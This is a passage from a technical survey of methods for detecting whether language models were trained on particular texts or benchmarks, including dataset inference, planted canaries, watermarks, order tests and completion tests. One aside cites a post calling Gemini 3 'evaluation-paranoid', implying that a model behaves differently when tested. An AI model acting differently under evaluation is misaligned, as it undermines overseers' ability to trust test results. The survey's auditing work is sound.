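3. Compute the same weighted sum for every text in the B parts.
4. Use a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the suspect texts look more like members than the comparison texts do.

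The second step is included because different scores work best on different kinds of text. The result is a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets had the same average. The arbiter repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile, with the held-back text as the comparison set. With the largest model, 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-back texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. When they compared held-back texts with other held-back texts, every p-value was above 0.1. Their way of combining p-values is strict, since ten results of 0.05 combine to 0.40, so a threshold of 0.1 is less lenient than it sounds.

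These are far stronger results than any membership test achieves on single texts, and a short calculation shows why. If two groups of n texts do not differ, the AUC of a score will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of √((2n + 1) / (12n²)). The number of standard errors between the observed AUC and 0.5 is:

z = (AUC − 0.5) / √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard error of the AUC is 0.0129. An AUC of 0.55 is nearly useless for judging a single text, but it gives a z of 3.9 against chance (0.5).

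| Texts on each side | Standard error | z for an AUC of 0.55 | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 3.9 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 12.2 | 10⁻³⁴ |

The formula gives the same z whatever the cause of the 0.55 AUC. Suppose the developer used none of the texts, but the published ones are slightly more polished, so that a random published text scores above a random draft 55% of the time. The z is again 3.9. Adding more texts makes the result look more certain whether the cause is training or polish, because a larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove a distribution shift. The t-test's null hypothesis is that the two sets have the same average score, so an auditor can correctly reject it even when the developer used none of the texts.

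Maini and colleagues state that dataset inference requires the two sets to come from the same distribution and the comparison set to have stayed private. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that the method can fail even in an apparently ideal case. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had trained on. The method wrongly detected training in all five versions of the test, which took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. A neural text classifier could barely tell the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

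Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the posts' different topics. A related problem is probably that they shuffled whole posts, while the t-test treated each passage as independent evidence. Twenty-five passages from a post about gardening share its vocabulary, so they provide the auditor with much less evidence than 25 separate posts would. An arbiter could reduce the error by counting each post once, but would then need many more posts.

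Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found the same weakness on OLMo 2. They tested whether the model had been trained on the training portions of two question sets, MMLU and DROP, using the test portions for comparison. OLMo 2's developers had not used either training portion, but dataset inference flagged both as training data at all three model sizes. With matched texts from the Pile, the same method was correct in 28 of 32 cases and produced no false positives.

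### Writing the comparison texts by machine

Few authors keep a large private set of suitable drafts, so Zhao and colleagues generate one. They cut the author's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune a language model on most of them. They then give the model the beginning of each remaining passage and have it generate an ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set.

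Generated text always differs somewhat from the original. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the passages, their text classifier detected the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.52 with generated endings, but the blog experiment had shown that a difference of this size can cause a false accusation.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the audited model's membership scores. If the developer did not use the documents, the two classifiers should do equally well. If the second does better, they attribute the improvement to the audited model's training on the documents. They also limit how the second classifier can use the scores, because generated text is often simpler than human text and the classifier could otherwise identify it by its low loss.

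Tests on 16 parts of the Pile, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, gave p-values below 0.05 for all the members and above 0.05 for all the non-members. But four kinds of non-member text, including code and legal documents, had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly flagged all four as training data.

The main weakness is the text-only classifier, which has to detect every difference between the real and the generated endings. If it misses one that affects the audited model's loss, the second classifier will outperform it for a reason unrelated to training. Zhao and colleagues use a small classifier trained on 2,000 endings, because larger ones overfit when there is so little text.

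The method also needs a lot of text to train the generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 texts from each of four parts of the Pile, about the size of a benchmark, the generated endings were easy to recognize and the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 16. All four times the method detected training, it was wrong. With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, it was right in 23 cases and had no false positives, though it missed more than half of the members. The method is therefore more suitable for a large archive than for one book or benchmark.

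### Rare members and false accusations

The problem so far has been that the false positive rate is unknown. Even a known rate can mislead if few of the candidate texts were in the training data.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which 1% are members, using a test that catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. There are 100 members, and the test flags 5 of them. There are 9,900 non-members, and it flags 99. Of the 104 accusations, 99 are wrong. The outcome depends heavily on how common members are:

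| Share of members among 10,000 candidates | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% |

An outside auditor seldom knows which row applies. The test in this example is also better than most. It flags members five times as often as non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best tests on OLMo 2's pretraining data flagged members about three times as often as non-members.

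Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, respond by controlling the share of wrong accusations instead of the false positive rate. They compare each candidate with n texts that the auditor knows are non-members:

p = (1 + number of known non-members that score at least as much like members) / (n + 1)

Liu, Zeng and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for handling many tests at once. The auditor sorts the p-values of the m candidates from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most (k/m) × α, and flags the k texts with the lowest p-values. Here α is the share of accusations the auditor will allow to be wrong. Before applying the procedure, Liu, Zeng and colleagues lower the p-values according to their estimate of how many candidates are members, so the method can flag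 more texts.

This is demanding when members are rare. With 10,000 candidates and α at 10%, flagging just five texts requires their p-values to be about 0.00005 or lower. With n known non-members, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the auditor needs about 20,000 known non-members, and every one must look less like a member than each of the five flagged texts.

On WikiMIA, with a target of 5% wrong accusations, the actual share was 4.9% for one Pythia model. But the method found few members at strict targets. With a target of 10%, it found between 0.5% and 6% of members, depending on the model and the score. With a target of 50%, it found 86% in one case, but up to half of the accusations may then be wrong.

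The guarantee also requires the known non-members to come from the same distribution as the non-members among the candidates. WikiMIA meets this condition easily because all its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. An auditor checking older documents would need other older documents that the developer is known not to have used. Using recent ones instead would void the guarantee, for the same reason that post-cutoff texts fail with any other test.

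### Comparing with models older than the text

An auditor may be able to get around the third premise by using models whose training ended before the article was written. The auditor cannot retrain the developer's model without the article, but an earlier version of the same model may be a close enough substitute.

However, the newer version differs from the older one in many other ways. It may be larger, and it has trained on later news, including other people's reports of the same events. Its loss on the article will probably be lower even if the developer left the article out of the training data. The 52 scores used by Maini and colleagues include comparisons with models trained only on freely licensed or machine-written text, but these models are even less like the audited model than the older version is.

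The auditor can partly correct for this with control texts. Suppose that, between two versions of a model, the average loss on a newspaper's published articles from 2025 falls from 2.60 to 2.30. On unpublished articles from the same newsroom and months, it falls from 2.62 to 2.35. The improvement is 0.30 on the published articles and 0.27 on the unpublished ones, so at most 0.03 needs a special explanation. Training on the published articles could explain this difference, but so could other websites quoting them, or editors rejecting the unpublished articles for being unusual.

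This comparison is better than a raw score because it removes whatever makes both groups easier for the newer model. It still depends on matching the published texts with the unpublished ones and requires access to an older model, which the company may have withdrawn.

### Using weak evidence to start an inquiry

Zhang and colleagues show that an outsider cannot guarantee a low false positive rate for ordinary text, but they do not show that the rate is high. Economists and epidemiologists often draw conclusions from non-randomized comparisons and support them by ruling out other explanations. An auditor can do the same with blind baselines, false cutoff dates and older models. The conclusion may be reasonable, but it is a judgement without an error rate, and a developer can always propose an explanation that the auditor did not check.

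According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the language technology researcher Ivan Habernal took a similar position in an October 2026 keynote. He said membership inference can provide evidence that a model was trained on a book but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about the training data.

Membership tests can still help investigators decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues themselves approve of using them as an easy filter before a more demanding check, since the filter's exact false positive rate then matters much less. In the example with 10,000 documents, an investigator who checked the 104 flagged ones would find 5 members, compared with about 1 in 104 documents chosen at random. This would save useful work for a regulator who can ask the developer for records. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright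 case, the court relied on documents and the company's own admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

The scores save no time if they result from a distribution shift. The flagged documents might just be the oldest ones, and no more likely than the rest to be in the training data. The investigator would waste time but would not reach a false verdict, as long as nobody treats the list as a finding before checking it.

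## Random marks planted before training

Unlike tests on ordinary text, the rank test on a random nine-digit number has a known limit on its false positive rate, because nothing else in the model's training depends on which number was drawn. However, the test only works if the model memorizes the number. Most research on canaries is therefore about how long they must be and how often they must appear.

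### Planting and testing a number

Suppose a news site wants to know whether future models train on its 500 articles.

1. **Draw.** The site draws a nine-digit number at random, say 730-518-264. It leaves a dated record with a third party, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing the number after seeing the model.
2. **Publish.** It adds the number to every article, in a part of the page that crawlers collect but browsers don't display.
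3. **Wait.** A developer releases a model that may have trained on the articles.
4. **Rank.** An auditor draws 9,999 other nine-digit numbers and measures the model's loss on all 10,000, using the same introductory words each time.

If 39 of the other 9,999 candidate numbers have a loss as low as the planted number's or lower, the planted number ranks 40th out of 10,000, and the false positive rate is at most 0.4%. If 3,000 do, the auditor has no meaningful evidence that the model was trained on the planted number. An auditor who tests ten models and reports only the best result has to multiply the false positive rate by ten, which raises 0.4% to 4%.

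Zhang and colleagues add that the mark should carry no useful information. Nobody will quote a hidden number, so publishing it doesn't change the rest of the web the way publishing Harry Potter did. An invented village in a travel article would be riskier, because other travel sites might copy it.

The site could instead draw a different number for each article. It would then have 500 separate draws to test, but each number might appear only once in the training data. The better choice depends on how readily models memorize random text.

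### How often a trap has to appear

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They worked with its developers, who put texts containing traps directly into the training data. The experiment therefore tested whether a model memorizes a trap, but not whether a trap on a website would reach a training set.

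They used another model, LLaMA-2 7B, to generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted each one into a different public-domain book between 1 and 1,000 times. CroissantLLM saw the marked books twice. For non-members, they generated more sequences in the same way and left them out. The most effective test divided a sequence's loss under CroissantLLM by its loss under LLaMA-2. Its AUCs were:

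| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with many copies were clearly detectable. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, roughly doubling the length of the average book in the experiment. That would be impractical in a printed novel, but a large news site could hide the copies across thousands of pages.

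Even an AUC of 0.748 is weak evidence from a single trap. It means that, on average, about a quarter of the sequences left out looked at least as much like members as the planted one. But a publisher with a different trap in each of n books could combine the ranks. If the model had not trained on the books, the average trap would beat half of its alternatives, with a standard error of 1/√(12n), so:

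z = (0.748 − 0.5) × √(12n)

With 20 books, z is 3.8, and the chance of such a result if the model had not trained on them is about 0.00006. The calculation is similar to the one in dataset inference, but here the marks are drawn at random, which rules out a distribution shift.

Traps with less predictable wording were easier to detect. For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least. This suggests that strings of random characters might work better than generated prose.

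### Random characters and hashes

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one random string to every document in a collection and compared the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. They trained many small models on parts of the Pile and measured how many standard deviations the planted string's loss was below the average for the other strings.

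Marking more documents made the string easier to detect, but going beyond about 200 documents helped little. Longer strings were also easier to detect because their average loss varies less from one random string to another, so an unusually low loss stands out more. With 256 marked documents, enlarging the training set weakened the mark in a 70-million-parameter model but hardly affected it in a 410-million-parameter model.

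Wei and colleagues also tried a mark that readers cannot see. They replaced some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, which changes how the model splits words into tokens. They chose the letters at random, either once for the whole collection or separately for each word in it. Choosing separately for each word worked better and was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. When several owners marked their collections this way, the marks weakened one another because the model had then seen most of the altered spellings somewhere. A developer could also erase such a mark by converting the characters back to ordinary letters.

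Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger model, BLOOM, which is open and has 176 billion parameters. They used existing hashes rather than planting marks of their own. A hash is a fixed-length string of seemingly random characters that a program computes from a file, and programmers often paste hashes into questions on Stack Exchange. Because most of BLOOM's training data is public, the researchers could count how often each hash occurred in it.

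Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times reliably had a loss at least two standard deviations below that of random strings. This threshold gives a false positive rate below 5%, which is still too high for a serious accusation. But one 128-character hash was ten standard deviations below after 12 occurrences, while the 32-character hashes reached that level only after more than 100 occurrences. Two long hashes that occurred many times gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document. An owner should therefore spread a mark over many pages instead of repeating it on one.

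BLOOM needed far fewer copies of a mark than CroissantLLM did. It has about 135 times as many parameters and trained on about an eighth as many tokens, and its marks were hashes, which are less predictable than the generated prose used for CroissantLLM. Commercial developers rarely disclose model or training set sizes, so an owner cannot calculate in advance how many copies to plant.

Privacy researchers are also looking for canaries that models memorize more easily. According to *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 method by Panda and colleagues surrounds each canary with random tokens. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) has a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes it choose less likely words. Both methods require someone to insert the canaries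 into the training set. A developer can do this to measure how much its own model leaks, but an outsider would have to publish the canaries and hope that the developer collects them.

### Marks already present in published text

Rossi and colleagues extend the idea behind the BLOOM test to material that nobody marked on purpose. Many web pages and code files contain hashes, shortened links or cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone who knows the format can generate more strings of the same kind to serve as the alternatives that were not drawn.

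They generated 127 alternatives for each of 100 such identifiers in a suspect collection, then ranked each real identifier against its alternatives using a classifier that combined several membership scores. If a model had not trained on the collection, every rank should be equally likely, so they tested whether the ranks departed from a uniform distribution. In all 31 cases where a Pythia or OLMo model had trained on the collection, the p-value was about 0.003 or lower. In seven checks on text the models had not trained on, the p-value was never below 0.06.

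These are impressive results for so few strings, but seven negative checks are too few to confirm a low false positive rate. The result also depends heavily on the classifier, since none of the six individual scores had an AUC above 0.51 for Stack Exchange identifiers and the largest Pythia model. The generated strings must also match the real format exactly. When the researchers deliberately got details such as capitalization wrong, the test produced false positives.

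A hash may also appear on other sites, in which case a strong result shows only that the model trained on some page containing that hash, not necessarily the owner's. The method cannot help with a novel or an exam that contains no such strings.

### Marking a benchmark

Random strings could interfere with a benchmark's questions, so its maker has less freedom to insert them. The maker can instead put the randomness into the wording with a statistical watermark. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, and a language model rewrites the text with a bias towards green tokens. The result reads like ordinary prose but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

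A model that trains on watermarked text may pick up a slight preference for those green tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect this preference with a low false positive rate when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. A benchmark is a far smaller share of any large training set, so *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tests the model on the benchmark questions themselves. It rewrites the questions with a watermark, feeds them to the suspect model and counts how often the model's predicted next tokens are green.

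Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use watermarks to create matched versions of each benchmark question. A language model rewrites the whole benchmark several times, each time with a different watermark key. The benchmark's maker publishes one version chosen at random and keeps the others private. Later, an auditor with probability access compares the audited model's perplexity on each public question with its average perplexity on the private versions, which largely cancels out the question's difficulty.

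Every version of a text must come from the same process. A bag-of-words classifier could distinguish human-written text from machine rewrites with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but could not distinguish rewrites made with different keys.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method by continuing to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0000066, even though ordinary membership tests had AUCs of about 0.5 on the same questions. Without watermarks, the p-values were between 0.0014 and 0.02. The method produced no false positives on models that had not seen the marked questions. But the researchers inserted the data themselves, late in the model's training, so detection may be harder when a benchmark appears early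 in a much longer run.

The random draw also guarantees less than these p-values suggest. If a maker chooses once among six complete versions, the draw alone cannot support a false positive rate below one in six. The lower p-values also depend on the assumption that a model has no general preference for the published key. To check this, Rastogi and colleagues tested the same keys on questions outside the training data and found no significant preference. A maker could avoid the assumption by drawing separately for each question.

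*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires only text access to the model. The benchmark's maker adds some multiple-choice questions that contain unusual phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" For each phrase, the maker draws an answer letter at random and marks it as correct on every question containing that phrase. A model that trained on the benchmark may learn to give that letter whenever it sees the phrase.

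The auditor finds the model's most common answer for each phrase and counts how many match the drawn letters. With B phrases and K possible answers, a model that did not train on the benchmark matches each one with a probability of 1/K. The false positive rate for at least t matches is:

false positive rate = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t to B

C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With eight phrases, ten possible answers and at least seven matches, the rate is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 0.00000073.

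Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models for one pass on marked questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark. Afterward, four models matched all eight phrases and one matched seven. The original models matched none or one. A test with a single phrase would have been unreliable, because two of the five original models matched it by chance. On open-ended instructions, where the mark was a particular opening sentence, one contaminated model matched only four of eight phrases, a result with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

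The guarantee against false accusations is very strong, but the test's power to detect training on the marked data is less certain. The researchers inserted the data themselves, and in the main experiments they fine-tuned the models on nothing else. The test would miss a developer who collected the questions without the answers, and a developer who noticed the false answers could remove them.

### The BIG-bench string

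BIG-bench, a collection of language model tests from 2022, contains a canary with a different purpose. Its makers put the same long hexadecimal string in the test files so that developers could find and remove the files before training. Other benchmarks and blog posts about AI testing then copied the string.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* nevertheless lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the canary string. A model could not plausibly guess a random string of that length, so a model that reproduces it without web search, and without the string in its prompt, must have trained on a document that contained it.

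That document could have been something other than a benchmark, such as a blog post that quotes the string. Google has confirmed that it does not filter on the string but removes documents that contain known benchmark questions, so a post without any questions could remain. Outsiders cannot check how well this filtering works. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it concludes from the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

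Anthropic says it removed documents containing the string when it trained Claude Opus 4.5. If so, the model's ability to reproduce the string suggests the filter missed some copies. The company acknowledges that evaluation documents with unusual formatting can escape its filters, and that rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, remained in the data.

Two sources give more direct evidence about GPT-4, and the string alone could not have established what either reports. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a finding that GPT-4-base, a version of the model, could recall large portions of the code for several of 19 BIG-bench tasks. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, cite OpenAI as the source for the claim that BIG-bench examples leaked into GPT-4's training data.

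### How a mark can disappear

Deduplication can remove marks that depend on repetition. Removing duplicate documents doesn't affect strings repeated across different articles, but removing repeated passages would delete most copies. Meeus and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers mostly remove duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation and removing them may harm the model. They also found that common quality filters did not remove their traps, and that a standard web crawler collected one from an invisible part of a page.

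An owner can vary the copies of a trap to reduce the risk that deduplication removes them. Shilov and colleagues propose publishing one original trap along with altered versions, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. However, a developer who wants to remove random-looking strings can search for them directly.

Later training may also weaken a mark. Wei and colleagues left open whether marks survive the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which nearly every commercial model goes through. Most commercial services also no longer return the probabilities that the rank test and STAMP require.

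A missing signal does not show that the developer left the data out of training. CroissantLLM trained on all the planted traps, yet 25-token traps with 100 copies had an AUC of only 0.524. An owner testing one of these 25-token traps would most likely have found nothing.

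## Checking benchmark contamination from outside

Calling a benchmark contaminated may mean that its questions were in the training data, that its answers were, or that the model's score is higher as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe two cases where the evidence supports one claim but not another. The developers of Llemma, a family of open mathematics models, found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet the models do about as well on similar new problems. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral-7B, does much better on GSM8K than on new problems, but assigns GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with machine-written feedback on each step of a solution, which may have taught it the right reasoning without exposing it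 to the problems themselves.

Benchmarks are still easier to check than most text, partly because the auditor can combine weak evidence from many questions. Popular benchmarks exist in many copies online, and some developers train on the same questions repeatedly. Short, standardized problems can also leave a strong trace, as GSM8K did in OLMo 2. But even with many questions, a fair comparison is hard to find. Dataset inference wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks that OLMo 2's developers had not used.

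### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare a benchmark only with itself. Most benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that did not train on the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other, while a model that did may have learned which question follows which. The test has three steps:

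1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions at random and compute it again, repeating this m times.
3. Count the shuffles that are at least as probable as the published order.

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (m + 1)

If an auditor tries 99 shuffles and two of them are more probable than the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. If none are, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles allow. This is the rank test for random canaries, with shuffled orders in place of the numbers that were not drawn. Every order contains the same questions, so their difficulty and age don't affect the comparison.

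Very low p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also cut the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each block. For every block they compute:

s = log-probability in the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled versions

A t-test then checks whether the average s is above zero. If 50 blocks have an average s of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.003.

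To find how many copies of a benchmark the test needs to detect contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. The block version missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the limit of detection was about four copies.

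Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result as borderline, since at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time in about 30 tests.

The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, has a separate file for each subject. The test flagged 14 of these files in GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or in BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model could have trained on the files, so something about the order of the questions must make the files easier to predict, such as near-identical questions placed side by side.

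Later uses of the test need the same check. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports p-values below 0.001 for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on several multilingual benchmarks. One of them, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, almost any model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before publishing and say they have done so, which would remove this doubt.

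The auditor also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the developer must have trained the model on several copies of the benchmark with the questions in their original order. If the developer makes each question a separate training example and mixes them with other data, the model isn't trained on their order, and the test won't detect contamination no matter how many times each question appeared in training.

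### Newly written questions

An auditor who sees only a model's text output can look for a gap between its scores on the public questions and its scores on comparable new ones. Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems modelled on GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K examples and were asked to write a new problem that took a given number of steps to solve. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's.

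GSM1k and GSM8K problems are hard to tell apart. People who were asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k is probably no harder for people. Two models trained before GSM8K came out scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because models that old solve few such problems.

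Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is roughly 1.6 points, so an 8-point gap is well beyond chance, but a 2-point gap could be noise. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap. The strongest models of mid-2024 had almost no gap, but the best of them scored above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for one.

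A gap may have causes other than contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists imperfect matching, a hidden difference in difficulty, and a model's adaptation to GSM8K's style. It also proposes running a blind baseline on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues add that developers may train on similar problems or choose the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. They found that models with larger gaps tended to give GSM8K's text higher probabilities, as one would expect from contamination, but the relationship was loose.

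Mistral-7B shows why the choice of test matters. The order test found no significant evidence that the model had trained on GSM8K (p = 0.51), but the Mistral family did consistently worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Both results could be right if the developer trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or on the test questions in a different order.

More recent comparisons use programming tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote them from scratch and kept them out of the public code projects they concern. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may reflect overfitting to the originals. But the two models come from different companies and lost similar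 amounts, which we would also expect if the changes simply made the tasks harder. Testing a model released before DeepSWE could help separate the two explanations.

### Reworded questions and later exams

Rewording the public questions takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic, for example, keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes names and numbers. In the original study, Gemma-7B scored 50% on a sample of unchanged problems and 25.6% on the variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment and got 48% and 47.7%. The original table gives the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the model, so the large drop may be a reporting error. Other gaps appeared in both studies. Phi-2's score fell from 53% to 41.4% in the original and from 60% to 39.7% in the repeat.

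*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded MMLU questions and found that accuracy fell most in the subjects whose questions were easiest to find online. It concludes that much of the models' MMLU performance comes from recognizing memorized content. The pattern fits that conclusion, but those subjects were mainly science and mathematics, where a small change of wording can make a question ambiguous or harder. An auditor could check for this by giving both versions to people, or to a model older than the benchmark. Rewording can also miss contamination, since a model that learned the answer from a paraphrase or a translation may do equally well on both versions.

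Auditors can use annual exams to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If a model does much better on the last exam before its cutoff than on the first one after it, the earlier questions may have been in its training data. The later exam may also be harder, and the samples are often tiny. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 questions a year. A model that solves 21 of them one year and 15 the next has dropped 20 percentage points, but that is only 1.6 standard errors. Auditors can check for a difference in difficulty by giving the same two exams to a model whose cutoff falls before both. If that model's score drops by as much, the difference in difficulty is probably the cause.

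### Completing questions

A model that can complete a benchmark question from its opening gives more direct evidence of contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% or 80% of each mathematics problem and counted how often they produced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, before AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used in the paper.

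| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The figures for MATH-500 are very hard to explain unless Qwen trained on those problems or close copies. The recent problems provide a baseline, which most completion tests lack. When shown 80% of the text, both models completed some problems written after their training, probably because many competition problems end with a stock phrase. An auditor should therefore show less of each question and always include some questions newer than the model.

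Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. It may have recalled the rest of those problems and then solved them, so this result does not show that the answers were in its training data.

Tests of this kind find very little on ordinary training text. In OLMo-DETECT, the completion prompt and the multiple-choice quiz performed close to chance. Shi and colleagues found them hardly better on OLMo 2's mid-training data, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, even though half of that average came from the easily detected GSM8K problems. The prompts missed a signal that was plain in the probabilities, so a failed completion is poor evidence that a question was absent from the training data.

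A related test hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because they could guess the hidden option from a pattern in the others, such as 80 from 10, 20 and 40.

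### Models that recite the rest of the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, uses no hint at all. It gave four open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. A test question that was not in the prompt counted as leaked if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and reference answer.

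Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, along with the reference code. In one run it continued through the next four problems in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. ERNIE's output is evidence that its training data included both the questions and the answers, but we can't tell from it whether Baidu added the test on purpose or collected one of the many public copies.

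Even this strict rule can produce false matches. For each of the four models, it flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked, but WinoGrande's questions come in pairs that differ by only a few words, so a model shown one question can often write the other without having seen it. The paper acknowledges this and leaves these figures unmarked in its table of leaks, but it still appears to count the matches when it adjusts the models' scores. The rule can also miss real leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, but the rule flagged only 6.1% of HumanEval+ for ERNIE, presumably because the reference code is different.

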